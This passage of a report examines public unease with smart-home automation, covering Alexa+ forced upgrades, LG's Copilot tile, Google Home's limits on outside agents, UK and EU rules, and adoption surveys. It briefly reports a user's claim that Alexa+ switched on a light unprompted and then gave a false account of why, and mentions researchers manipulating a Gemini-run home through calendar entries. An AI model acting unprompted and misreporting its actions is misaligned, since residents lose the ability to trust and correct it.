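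The prompt did little to calm people. In the week after the advertisement, nearly half of social-media conversations about Ring were negative, according to the law journal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026) that cameras able to find a dog across a neighbourhood could be made to find a person. Nissenbaum's theory accounts for this reaction better than reactance does, because the critics minded less about who pressed "share" than about street footage being used for a purpose that passers-by, who have no setting to change, would not expect.

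Defenders and critics of Search Party both used weak numbers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the feature had found 99 dogs in 90 days. Engadget compared this with the roughly ten million pets that go missing in America each year and calculated a success rate of about 0.005%. The ten million includes cats, as well as dogs whose owners never used the app, so the rate does not measure how well the feature works when somebody asks for help.

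Within days of the advertisement, Ring ended a partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells surveillance technology to police forces. Ring called it a joint decision, Janjevic (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*. Search Party, the feature that had angered people, had nothing to do with Flock, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a* (2026). Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, spent the following days explaining Search Party to the press, which Holman (2026) in *The New York Times* called an "apology tour".

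### An icon that nobody could delete

In December 2025, owners of LG televisions found that a software update had put a tile for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on their home screens. They could hide it but not remove it. Heise's *Smart TVs* noted that the tile was only a shortcut that opened a website in the television's browser, so LG had not installed a program in the usual sense.

LG made the same point in a statement to Tom's Hardware on 19 December, adding that the microphone would work only with the customer's consent. It also promised to let people delete the icon but gave no date, according to MobileSyrup's *LG walks back unremovable Microsoft Copilot on TVs* (2025).

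The tile cost nothing, and it changed no settings and collected no data just by being there. It did nothing until somebody selected it, so the annoyance seems to have been mainly about the loss of a choice. People had assumed that they decided what appeared on their own television, but they could only hide the tile, not delete it. Some may also have suspected that it did more than it appeared to, since LG felt the need to deny that it was an embedded service.

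The Copilot icon got the headlines, but a less visible setting gave better grounds for suspicion. One owner reported that LG's Live Plus feature, which recognises what is on the screen and can use it for recommendations and advertising, was also on by default. Windows Central repeated the report in *Microsoft and LG are forcing Copilot onto smart TVs*, but had no LG set to check it on.

### A new assistant overnight

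In January 2026 Amazon began moving some Prime members from the old Alexa to Alexa+ without asking them. The device gave a brief notice, and the owner did not have to do anything, according to EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*. People noticed because the voice had changed. Some complained that the device gave responses they had not asked for and that they felt it was monitoring them.

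In *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, Ticong (2026) found that many of the objections on Reddit concerned consent and the controls for opting out. Cost cannot explain the complaints, because Amazon includes Alexa+ in Prime and charges $19.99 a month only to people without Prime. Users could also bring back the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus," according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026), although one user claimed to have received a flood of advertisements after doing so.

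Other objections were about quality. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* lists slow answers, too many advertisements, disliked voices and a missing feature for reading Kindle books aloud. A person who says "nobody asked me" may be annoyed mainly because the replacement is worse, and might have welcomed a better one introduced without asking.

The experience of people who chose Alexa+ helps to separate these motives, and some of them also gave it up. Martin Thalberg, a German journalist with several Echo devices, tried it in the autumn of 2026 and turned it off after a week. He had used the old Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and complained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon had spoiled the things that worked.

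His complaint matches several in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026). One owner had to repeat a command to turn off the lights. When asked to switch off a lamp in ten minutes, the assistant got stuck creating and confirming a routine. Another owner's Alexa could not find any of ten smart plugs. Some users opted out of Alexa+ to get the simpler assistant back. Failures like these are a reason to reject an AI agent, but they are different from unease about being overruled.

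### What the companies changed

| Episode | Kind | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Echo laughter, March 2018 | Wrong inference, perhaps also malfunction | Changed the command within a day |
| Recording sent to a contact, May 2018 | Wrong inference | Said it was evaluating options |
| Sidewalk, June 2021 | Imposed default | Launched it with an opt-out |
| Copilot on LG televisions, December 2025 | Imposed default | Promised a way to delete the icon |
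| Alexa+ upgrades, January 2026 | Imposed default | Provided a spoken command to go back |
| Search Party, February 2026 | Imposed default | Ended an unrelated partnership |
| Breathing noises, mid-2026 | Malfunction | Announced a fix |
| Repeated "la", autumn 2026 | Malfunction | Confirmed the fault |

Companies repair malfunctions because nobody gains from them, but they impose defaults for business reasons, and none of the responses in the table made an imposed default opt-in. The protests over Sidewalk did not stop Amazon from using the same approach for Search Party and Alexa+ several years later. The approach is tempting because it reaches many people who would never have asked for the feature. Amazon says that 97% of its devices support Alexa+, for example, so EMARKETER expected the automatic upgrade to reach most of the 22.7% of Americans who use Alexa.

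Asking for permission would have addressed much of the complaint about Sidewalk, the Copilot icon and the Alexa+ upgrade. It would not have stopped the speakers from saying "la", and it had already failed in Danielle's case. People who say they want AI to ask first may have any of these situations in mind.

### Complaints without a count

These episodes became public because they were strange, frightening or funny. Automation that works as intended rarely makes the news, and a default setting that slightly bothers a million people may get less attention than one incident in which a fish died. A fault in an Amazon product is also bigger news than the same fault in a little-known brand, which may be why Amazon appears so often.

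Many of the complaints reached reporters through Reddit, where one person's story can spread widely. One of these, reported by Android Authority in January 2026, best fits the popular fear. A user said Alexa+ had turned on a light without permission and then insisted that someone had told it to. If the account is true, the assistant both acted unprompted and gave a false explanation. But the evidence is the user's own record of a conversation with the assistant, which is weaker than the evidence for cases that companies confirmed.

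Larger groups of complaints are also hard to interpret. More than 6,400 Amazon employees belonged to the testing channel where the engineer reported the dead fish, and Business Insider found that dozens of them said routine tasks had broken down. That is around 1% of the members, but those who stayed silent may or may not have had trouble. Amazon's statement that most feedback on Alexa+ was positive also leaves out users who gave none. Anyone who saw the Ring advertisement could join the online argument, whether or not they owned a camera.

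A few people acted on their anger. Danielle unplugged her Echo, an Amazon tester unplugged his, and some users went back to the old Alexa. The companies gave the press explanations and promises, but no count of customers who returned a device or switched a feature off.

The closest figures to such a count are mixed. Fast Company's *Amazon wants Alexa+ to be the reason you keep Prime* reports that people use Alexa+ two to three times as much as its predecessor, but also that American searches for how to cancel Prime have risen by 110%. Heavier use may mean that people enjoy longer conversations, or that they have to repeat their requests. People who search for how to cancel may not do so, and they might want to leave because of Prime's price, deliveries or television programmes. A more direct measure would be the share of automatically upgraded members who told Alexa to go back to the old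 version and never returned to Alexa+. Amazon could calculate this because those requests pass through its servers.

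## Limits that makers and regulators set

The companies in those episodes mostly responded after something had gone wrong, but makers also set limits in advance. A feature may stay off until somebody turns it on, require a tap before acting, be unable to do certain jobs, or keep a record of what it did. Regulators require a few of these limits. Public unease explains some of the limits, but a maker would want a PIN on the front door even if every customer were comfortable with software running the house.

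### What an outside agent can do in Google Home

When Google opened Google Home to other companies' agents in September 2026, it brought several of these limits together in one product. Constantin lists what early testers built. An agent can summarise footage from several cameras, so a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. It can also use the devices' records to count a family's weekly loads of laundry, speak through a Google speaker when it finishes a long task, and build its own control panel to replace the screens in Google's app.

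These examples mostly involve agents reading and reporting information. None has an agent changing the heating unprompted, although a connected agent can. Google stops agents from unlocking doors, but an agent can still work out from the event history when the house is usually empty, which would be useful to a burglar. Neither the children in the clips nor a cleaner filmed by the same cameras chose to share the footage with an outside agent. Blocking the lock does not control where such information goes, which is what matters in Nissenbaum's theory.

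Connecting an agent to Google Home takes a lot of work. The resident must create a cloud project, turn on the programming interface for Google Home, configure the screen on which an account holder grants access, and give the agent an ID and a secret code. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration and supplies a prompt for this, but in September the prompt still pointed to a test server. Hardly anyone will connect an agent this way by accident, so the difficulty protects residents, though Google may never have thought of it as a protection. It will disappear if Google reduces the setup to a single tap, as companies usually try to do.

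### Why the door stays locked

An older rule for companies that make locks, alarms and cameras is the best clue to why agents may not unlock doors. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires an extra check for certain voice commands. If a resident says "Unlock the door", Google's assistant passes the request to the lock maker's software, which rejects it and requests a PIN. The assistant asks the resident for the PIN and resends the request with the answer. The lock maker's software checks the PIN and, if it is correct, unlocks the door. After too many wrong PINs, the software can refuse to continue and direct the person to the lock maker's app.

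Google requires a PIN for unlocking, for opening doors, garages, gates and windows, for disarming an alarm, for switching a camera on or off, and for restarting or updating a router. Locking a door or arming an alarm needs at most a "yes". The rule is strictest where a mistake would leave the house exposed, and Google advises against relying on a simple yes or no for security devices. In the Portland recording, Alexa mistook a stray word for a "yes", whereas background speech from a television is very unlikely to include the right four or six digits.

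A PIN is useful because it suggests that someone allowed to open the door is making the request. If the household gives the code to an agent, entering it shows only that the agent has the code. An agent can also send the request while everyone is asleep. A complete block is therefore a natural extension of the PIN rule to software that acts by itself, although this is an inference about Google's reasoning.

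Google's caution about doors has continued through three generations of software and began long before pollsters asked about AI agents, so the 2025 and 2026 surveys cannot have caused it. Chrome Unboxed described the extra check for unlocking doors when Google introduced its 2021 policy for device makers. In November, Willison (2024) quoted Google's help text for Gemini, which barred the assistant from some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors and gave users a link to the Google Home app instead. The text also described the controls as being for convenience only, which suggests that Google was concerned about liability. According to TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore*, Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions sooner than planned after researchers showed that outsiders could manipulate a Gemini-run home through Google Calendar.

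The block also treats a locked door as safe, which is wrong when someone has gone out to the bins without a key.

Other makers set similar limits. Amazon leaves voice unlocking off until the customer turns it on, and Alexa then asks for a PIN. For years, Apple's Home app has required someone to tap a notification before an automation triggered by arriving home can unlock a door. Home Assistant lets owners choose which devices its voice assistant can control, so that nobody opens a lock or garage door by accident. Its users are mostly enthusiasts, and the project lets them decide what to allow, even for outside agents.

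Homey, a maker of smart-home hubs, lets customers connect ChatGPT or Claude. For ChatGPT, a customer on a paid plan turns on developer mode, pastes in a web address, ticks a box marked "I understand and want to continue", and signs in. That one tick takes the place of approving each action the agent later takes within its permissions.

### One person's consent

Asking once, at the start, is the easiest form of consent for both companies and residents. Google's early access to Gemini for Home is opt-in, and so is Amazon's automatic version of Hunches. Ask Home, the part of Google's app that answers questions and writes automations, also requires a resident to request or confirm each fact before it is saved, except during initial setup, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*. A resident can also ask "What do you remember?" and delete everything after confirming.

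These controls belong to the account holder. Only administrators aged 18 or over can use most of Ask Home. Google's release notes for May 2026 give "our nanny's name is Alice" as an example of a fact worth saving, and Google suggests the question "When did the nanny come home?" In this example, the parent confirms that the software may remember Alice. The software can then answer questions about her movements, although she may live in the house and has not confirmed anything.

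Google lets an administrator give other people a more limited role and, according to the company, decide whether they can change settings or see activity such as camera history. These limits protect the household from a careless guest or child, but they can also make partners less equal by letting one see who came and went while the other cannot.

### When "yes" becomes a habit

Suppose a home agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one proposal in 500 is bad. The resident will see a bad proposal about once every 25 days, and will catch it if they read every prompt. A resident who reads one prompt in ten and taps "yes" to the rest will catch a bad proposal only about once every 250 days, while still responding to 20 prompts a day.

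The best recent measurements come from programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these prompts. Most of the proposals were probably fine, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But a user who had stopped reading the prompts would be right to approve them nearly every time, and would have little reason to start reading again.

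Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of a coding agent let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. A programmer at a screen can work that way, but a resident may not notice a change to the heating for hours.

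One response is for assistants to ask users fewer questions. Google listed fewer "unnecessary questions" among its improvements to Gemini in April 2026, though it meant clarifying questions, not security checks. Asking only about sensitive matters did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it depends on the software recognising which matters are sensitive.

Makers can also discourage people from confirming by reflex by requiring more effort, such as recalling and saying a PIN. That would be too much effort for a lamp. To show programmers how confirmation works, Google's instructions for device makers include an example in which a resident asks the assistant to dim the living-room light and has to answer "Are you sure?" A family asked this every evening would soon go back to the wall switch. The effort has to match the possible harm, but makers usually set it before knowing who lives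 in the house, and a mother with a newborn may consider a light coming on in the nursery a serious matter.

### Spending caps, activity logs and undo

A spending cap limits the loss from a mistake without requiring the customer to approve each purchase. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, can buy a product automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has chosen. An agent limited to £20 an order can still spend £600 in a month of daily orders, so the household also needs a monthly cap. Spending caps don't prevent harmful purchases, such as a £3 jar of peanut butter for a household with an allergic child. Most of Forrester's respondents did not consider a limit of this kind enough.

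Activity logs let residents find out what happened and why. They help most with repeated faults, such as a boiler that fires every Thursday in an empty house, and least with a single harmful action, because people read the log only afterwards, if at all. Logs also reveal what people in the house do, such as a teenager going out after promising to stay in.

Google Home stores its own device history, so residents can check an agent's account of its actions against that record. If they use a control panel that the agent built, they may have only the agent's account to rely on. A separate record could have settled the Reddit user's dispute with Alexa+ about the light.

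An undo option works best when the action has no lasting effects, and only if someone is awake to use it, but the family near Houston was asleep. A well-designed override also lets people change what a device does today without changing what it does on other days. Google's one-tap pause for its thermostats does this, but the 2012 Nest did not.

### Processing inside the home

A system that analyses data on a hub or phone does not need to send it to the maker. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video uses a HomePod speaker or Apple TV in the house to detect people, pets and cars in camera footage, then encrypts the video before storing it online. Since 2022, Samsung has moved much of SmartThings' processing from its servers to the hub, which also lets some automations run when the internet fails. Home Assistant runs on a computer in the home.

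In March 2025, by contrast, Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of a few Echo models in the United States process their spoken requests on the device instead of sending the recordings to the company. Amazon linked the change to its new generative AI features, which depend on its servers.

The most capable large language models are too big to run on a home hub, so their appeal draws households away from local processing. A household that runs Home Assistant on its own hardware but connects it to ChatGPT sends the state of its lights and heating outside the home again. Local processing also does not make software less likely to act unprompted, or protect people in the home from one another. A camera that recognises a nanny without using a server still sends reports on her to her employer.

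### What Britain requires

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, published its final guidance for makers of smart products on 11 June 2026. Makers should collect only the data they need, be open about how they use it and give people meaningful control over it, according to the ICO's *Think your smart toaster is just making toast?* (2026). The guidance covers information, so it sets no rules on when a thermostat may turn itself down. It can still limit what the thermostat does, because a heating system with no good reason to collect phone locations cannot use them to decide that the family is out.

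In the regulator's May 2026 survey of 2,080 UK adults, 97% owned at least one smart device, but only 14% clearly understood how their devices collect and use personal data. Three-quarters would be surprised if a smart toaster were collecting it. This is a problem for any system of consent, because most people are agreeing to something they don't clearly understand. The ICO plans to check whether makers of connected televisions are getting genuine consent. Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? welcomed the guidance but said companies that ignore the rules must face consequences.

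The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 give owners in Great Britain the right to override their car chargers' automatic settings. Most chargers sold for homes and workplaces must come with default charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners must be able to accept, change or remove these hours when they first use the charger, and to override them later. The charger also waits for a random period of up to ten minutes before it starts, so that thousands of cars do not begin drawing power at once, but owners can cancel this delay.

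Here the law imposes a default, as Amazon did with Sidewalk and for much the same reason, but a charger must offer its owner the choice at first use. The Energy Act 2023 gives ministers power to regulate other appliances, such as heat pumps, that can change their electricity use in response to a signal. Heat pumps will be harder to regulate well than chargers, because delaying heat until midnight leaves a house cold all evening, whereas a car only needs to be charged by morning.

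### What EU law says about consent and automated decisions

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), silence, inactivity or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company reads information from a person's device, unless the company strictly needs the information to provide a service that the person explicitly requested. If a resident asks for heating that follows the family's movements, this exception covers the location data the service needs. Using the same data to choose advertisements requires separate consent.

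Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, but only when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, as refusing a loan does. It is therefore not a general ban on unprompted action by home devices. Dimming a lamp has no such effect. Cutting off a frail person's heating might, though that would be an unusual case. Even significant decisions are allowed in some circumstances, including when the person has given explicit consent. Britain inherited the article and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

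The GDPR also exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. The law applies to a smart thermostat's maker, but mostly not to a father who checks the thermostat's history to see when his daughter got home. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Czech homeowner František Ryneš, that a home camera filming the public street was not a purely household activity.

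Consumer law goes further on purchases. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, people do not have to pay for goods they never ordered, and silence does not count as consent. An online order binds them only if they explicitly acknowledge that they must pay. In 2019 a Munich appeal court applied these rules to Amazon's Dash Button, a small device that reordered a product such as washing powder at one press. The court found the button unlawful because customers did not see the price before they ordered. A washing machine that orders its own powder shows the customer even less before each order. Buyers also have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and an amendment that applies from June 2026 requires sellers to provide a withdrawal button. The right to withdraw does not cover fresh food, which is much of what a refrigerator would order.

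The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users access the data their connected products generate and pass it to another company. This can help residents check what a device did, but it can also help an outside agent gain access to that data.

### Security, liability, reliability or unease

| Limit | Likely reason | Basis for that view |
|---|---|---|
| PIN for unlocking by voice | Security | Google describes it as added security |
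| Extra confirmations in Gemini | Security | TechRadar reports that they followed a demonstrated weakness |
| No unlocking by outside agents | Security, perhaps liability | Inferred from Google's older rules |
| Opt-in early access to Gemini for Home | Reliability | Google calls some of its features "still learning" |
| Opt-in for automatic Hunches | Unclear | Amazon's instructions describe the setting, not the motive |
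| Override on car chargers | Practical need, perhaps public acceptance | Inferred from what the rule does |
| ICO guidance | Data protection and public concern | The ICO cites its own survey |

The ICO's guidance has the clearest connection to public feeling. The ICO announced it alongside findings that 42% of people had concerns about their data when buying smart devices and that 15% avoided the devices for that reason. However, 43% were willing to buy them for benefits that depended on their data, including automated routines. The ICO was also enforcing a law that predates the survey, and the survey measured concern about data rather than about machines acting unprompted.

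Liability is about to give makers a stronger reason to limit what their products do in Europe. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe compensation for injury or damaged property. Makers may add approval prompts partly so that they can say the customer agreed, and such prompts could be long, frequent and of little use to customers.

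How long a limit is likely to last depends partly on why it was set. If Amazon made automatic Hunches opt-in because its guesses were often wrong, it could turn the feature on for everyone once the guesses improved, as it did with Alexa+. A limit meant for customers who dislike having decisions made for them would still be needed after that improvement. Security limits are the least likely to loosen as the software improves, because a more capable agent is more useful to an intruder who takes it over.

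## Adoption figures and the other reasons people hold back

If unease keeps people from letting their homes act on their own, it should show in which devices they buy and which features they switch on. Pollsters, statistics offices and smart-home companies publish ownership figures. They publish much less about use, because the best record of which features a household has turned on is usually on the maker's servers.

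### Who owns what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent American figures, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 35% had a smart speaker, and fewer had a doorbell (18%), vacuum cleaner (13%) or thermostat (11%) that uses AI.

Pew's thermostat question is the closest any public survey comes to counting homes with automation that learns. Pew told respondents that some thermostats use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns and adjust the temperature on their own, and asked whether theirs was one. Eleven percent said yes, and another 4% were not sure. Some Nest owners switched off the learning features, and other people may not know that their thermostat learns, so the 11% is only a rough estimate of the share of homes where the heating could act unprompted.

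YouGov found similar ownership in Britain, where 35% had a smart speaker, 18% security cameras, 14% a smart thermostat and 12% smart lights. Smart meters were more common, at 39%, but energy suppliers usually install them as part of a national programme. Smart speakers mostly respond to commands, so someone can own one and still be among the 72% of Britons who would never trust AI to act without approval.

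Industry totals are much higher. The American home-security company Vivint (2025) announced that 85% of homeowners had at least one smart device. The figure comes from OnePoll's survey of 5,000 homeowners for the company in October 2025, so news stories about a "OnePoll survey" with a figure above 80% describe the same research. Vivint counted smart televisions, which 58% of the homeowners had, according to LightNOW's *AI Is Last On The List Of Desired Smart Home Features*. The survey left out tenants, who often can't replace a thermostat or a lock.

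The American surveys found similar figures for speakers, at 38% of Vivint's homeowners and 35% of Pew's adults. Their figures for thermostats differ more, at 29% and 11%, partly because Vivint counted all smart thermostats and Pew counted only those that people believed used AI.

Televisions also raise the European total. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 70.9% of people aged 16 to 74 used some internet-connected device in 2024, but only 14.2% used one to manage energy at home, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus IoT use above EU average* (2025).

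| Source | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, May 2026 | UK adults | Any smart device, including televisions, air fryers and fitness trackers | 97% |
| Vivint, October 2025 | US homeowners | Any smart-home device, including televisions | 85% |
| Cyprus Mail, from Eurostat, 2024 | EU residents aged 16–74 | Any connected device, including televisions and wearables | 70.9% |
| Parks Associates' *Smart home growth continues as Matter and AI drive ease of use*, end of 2025 | US internet households | A core smart-home device, such as a camera or doorbell | 49% |
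| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | A thermostat that uses AI | 11% |

Many owners counted in the higher totals would not call their own homes smart. In Vivint's survey, 41% of homeowners who used smart devices did not consider their homes smart.

### How many homes automate anything

No one has published the share of owners who have let software act on its own guesses, which would be the most useful figure for judging unease. Amazon could count the customers who have turned on automatic Hunches, but it has not released the number.

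The closest available figure for adoption comes from the market research company Parks Associates. Its *Consumer study highlights smart access routines*, published in May 2024, reported that 40% of American internet households with connected devices had at least one routine or link between several devices.

About 45% of American internet households owned a smart-home device in 2024, and 40% of those had a routine or a link between devices, so roughly 18% of all internet households had either. If the 40% still held at the end of 2025, when ownership had reached 49%, the share would be about 20%. Both figures probably overstate automation, because a link between two devices need not include a rule, and a resident may start a routine by hand.

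Many more people like the idea of routines than use them. Parks Associates found that a bedtime routine appealed to 82% of internet households, but only 16% of device owners had set one. For entertainment routines, the figures were 65% and 21%. The larger percentages include people who own no devices, and calling an idea appealing takes no effort. Still, fear of software making its own decisions is a poor explanation for most of the gap, because a bedtime routine can follow settings the resident chose or start with a tap, and neither requires the system to guess anything. Parks Associates blames how hard routines are to set up and the number of incompatible brands in a typical home.

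Unease may matter more at the next step, when people choose how their devices' routines start. Owners and non-owners alike preferred to start a routine by hand or set a schedule, and Parks Associates reports that devices making "automated or predictive" decisions were distinctly less popular. It gives no percentages, but the contents list of its paid study, *AI in the Smart Home* (2025), includes a chart of preferred ways to start a routine, so the figures are available only to customers.

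According to Amazon (2023), Alexa started 40% of smart-home actions without the customer saying anything, up from the 30% it had reported a year earlier. This is a share of actions, so it doesn't show how many households use automation. If one of ten households ran 18 scheduled actions a day and the other nine each gave three commands, Alexa would start 18 of the 45 actions, or 40%, although nine of the ten households automated nothing.

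### The reasons people give

Surveys disagree about why people hold back, mostly because they put different questions to different groups.

| Reason | Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals*: people who had never used a connected device | YouGov: Britons' concerns about smart appliances | Vivint: US homeowners | Circana's *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It* (2026): Americans who don't want AI in their devices |
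|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need | 41% | – | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| Cost | 9% | 35% | 53% | 43% |
| Stops working without the internet | – | 33% | – | – |
| Privacy | 8% | 31% | – | 59% |
| Hacking or security | 7% | 28% | – | – |
| Too many apps | – | – | 20% | – |
| Incompatible devices | – | 13% | 18% | – |
| Too complicated, or lack of skills | 6% | – | – | 15% |

A dash means the published summary gives no figure. Vivint's 53% is the share of homeowners who put cost first when considering a purchase, which doesn't necessarily mean they refused to buy because of it.

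Overall, survey respondents who don't have the product or don't want it most often say they don't need it, while wider groups most often cite cost. Unreliability and privacy come next, almost level in Britain, and incompatibility and too many apps come last. The order varies, however, and Spain's statistics office, INE, found that more internet users cited privacy (22.6%) than cost (15.8%), though "no need" still led with 34.3%.

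None of these lists includes "it would do things without asking me", so someone with that objection had to choose another answer or leave it out. YouGov's closest item was being locked out of a device, which worried 23%.

People can also have several objections at once. In Circana's survey, nearly two-thirds of those who didn't want AI in their devices said they had no need for it and 59% cited privacy, so more than a fifth must have given both reasons. Even if everyone who cited privacy had been reassured, many would still have had no use for the product. The survey covered phones and other devices as well as the home, and 65% of people who had heard of AI in devices wanted it in at least one, most often a phone.

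Many chatbots are free, so they help show why people hold back when cost is mostly not a factor. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who never used one for their reasons, lack of interest still came first, with 60% calling it a major reason, followed by concern about their personal information (54%) and distrust of the answers (45%).

What people own also reflects need and cost. In Britain, 12% of higher-income households had a smart washing machine or dryer, compared with 5% of lower-income households. In the United States, 63% of households with children owned a smart-home product, compared with 37% of those without, according to Parks Associates' *Smart Home Evolution*. Families may have more use for a camera or a lock that works from a phone, and parents have no obvious reason to be less uneasy than other people about machines that act alone.

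Too many apps and incompatible devices rank low as reasons not to buy, but may matter more after purchase. In Parks Associates' *OliverIQ Releases Multi-Protocol Hub with Complete Smart Home as a Service Offering*, the firm's Jennifer Kent lists trouble with installation, settings and getting products to work together among the top reasons buyers return devices. In a December 2024 survey by the home-warranty company American Home Shield, 46% of device owners reported connection problems and 29% of respondents said they spent more time managing their homes because of smart devices, according to Direct Message News' *Smart home tech is widespread in the US* (2026). One in ten regretted the investment.

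### Few people shop for AI

Only 12% of the homeowners in Vivint's survey named AI as a feature they wanted, the lowest share for any feature. Ease of use drew 54%, real-time alerts 38% and a battery for power cuts 36%. The low figure for AI does not necessarily reflect fear, because people usually shop for a result and not for the technology that produces it. Someone who wants an alert when a stranger is at the door, but not when a cat walks past, may not name AI, even though cameras now use it to do this.

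Some evidence points the other way. Parks Associates surveyed 8,000 American internet households and found that advertising a product as having AI could put buyers off. The survey also suggested that smart-home and security products might be exceptions, because the label helped people's intention to buy them slightly more than it hurt it.

Payment is stronger evidence of demand than stated interest. Parks Associates' *19% of Smart Home Device Owners Pay for Subscription Service* (2026) reports that 16% of American smart-home owners said in 2026 that they paid for a premium AI voice assistant, while 53% paid for no smart-home subscription at all. The 16% may include Prime members who count Alexa+ as something they pay for. When the company tested seven possible paid services, protection against hackers did best. Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home* reports that "agentic, automated experiences"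 and more conversational assistants were the least able to command a higher price.

People might refuse to pay for a home that acts on its own because the idea makes them uneasy, or because tasks like turning down the heating take them only a few seconds. The second explanation fits the rest of the results at least as well, since most of the ideas that did best in the company's test would prevent expensive problems that residents can't easily prevent themselves.

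### Faults in nine Norwegian homes

Helene Fiane Teigen, a researcher at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet), studied what it is like to live with smart devices for her doctorate. She was surprised by how little people worried about privacy. They mentioned it often but did not see it as a big problem, she explained in Digi.no's *Det er en maktubalanse, sier forsker på trådløs hjemmeteknologi* (2026). Most were very positive about the technology and complained mainly when something did not work or two products were incompatible.

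Some of her participants avoided devices with cameras or kept voice assistants out of the bedroom. Others were resigned, reasoning that their phones were as bad or worse. Many thought they were too ordinary to interest a company.

According to OsloMet's summary of the thesis, bad experiences came from losing control of the technology, and with it the home, or from feeling that outsiders could see into a private place. Participants emphasised the fun and convenience, and ignored or played down whatever conflicted with that.

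The two accounts are compatible if people describe a loss of control as a fault. Participants' voice assistants reacted to baby noises, podcasts and voices on television, and would suddenly play music or search for something random. In a survey, the owner would probably tick "unreliable", but may also have disliked the speaker doing something nobody had asked for. The figures for reliability can therefore include people who are uneasy about devices acting unprompted.

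The person who chose the technology may be the only one who can make it work. OsloMet's *The rise of digital housekeeping* describes a woman who sat in the dark until her husband came home because the assistant did not turn on the light she asked for. A more capable assistant or a switch would have served her better.

Teigen studied 12 people in nine households, all of whom already lived with smart devices, so her work can't show what keeps others away. She also thinks that Norwegians' trust in their authorities helps explain why they are so relaxed. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of Norwegians who had recently used a connected system to manage energy at home rose from 8% to 28%. Electricity prices jumped in those years, which gave many households a new need to manage their use.

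### Worried people who buy anyway

The American thermostat maker Copeland (2026) surveyed 2,000 homeowners and reported that 70% would replace their thermostat with a more private one. It also reported that only 8% had researched a maker's privacy policy before buying a smart thermostat, down from 13% in 2022. Over the same four years, the share of thermostat owners worried about data rose from 26% to 37%, while ownership of smart-home devices held steady.

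The gap between 70% and 8% is weaker evidence against homeowners' stated concern than it looks. The 70% is probably far too high as a forecast of sales, because nobody had to pay for the hypothetical replacement. But reading a privacy policy is also a poor measure of concern, because policies are long and a worried buyer may choose a familiar brand instead. More than half of the homeowners (55%) understood little or nothing about how makers use thermostat data, so they would have struggled to identify the more private model. Copeland promotes its own thermostats as protecting privacy, so it benefits from the larger number.

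Two more of Copeland's figures give a rough estimate of how much distrust reduces smart-thermostat ownership. In 2024, 73% of owners were confident that makers use data responsibly, against 58% of non-owners. If 29 of every 100 homeowners own a smart thermostat, as in Vivint's survey, Copeland's percentages imply that about 62 of the 100 trust the makers. About 34% of those 62 own one, compared with 21% of the other 38. If people who distrust the makers bought thermostats at the same rate as those who trust them, ownership would rise from 29 to about 34 in every 100.

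Five more thermostats per 100 homeowners is a modest but real effect. It could easily be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that trust leads people to buy, when people may instead come to trust a thermostat after living with it for years. The two surveys also come from different years, and the figures concern data rather than heating that adjusts itself.

The ICO's survey contains a similar contradiction. About 15% of British adults avoid smart devices because of concern about their data, yet 97% own at least one. If the 15% is a share of all adults, at least 12% own a smart device while saying they avoid them. They probably avoid particular kinds, such as speakers with microphones, and don't count their television as a smart device. The same person can want heating that follows a routine and worry about who sees the records, so the 43% who would buy for benefits based on their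 data and the 42% with concerns may overlap, although the ICO presents them as opposing halves of the public.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Survey on Smart Home Users’ Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) asked 401 American users about one type of device each. Depending on the type, between just over half and almost three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about security and privacy. The top reasons for using the device anyway, or for not worrying, were that its benefits outweighed the risks, the user's data would not interest anyone, hacking was unlikely and the maker was trustworthy.

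Participants rated voice assistants the least secure and least private of the five device types, but more participants owned one than any other type. Distrust does not always stop people from owning a cheap and useful device. But Haney and colleagues collected their data in February 2022, before assistants used large language models, and surveyed only current users, so they missed anyone whose worry had kept them from buying a device or led them to throw a speaker away.

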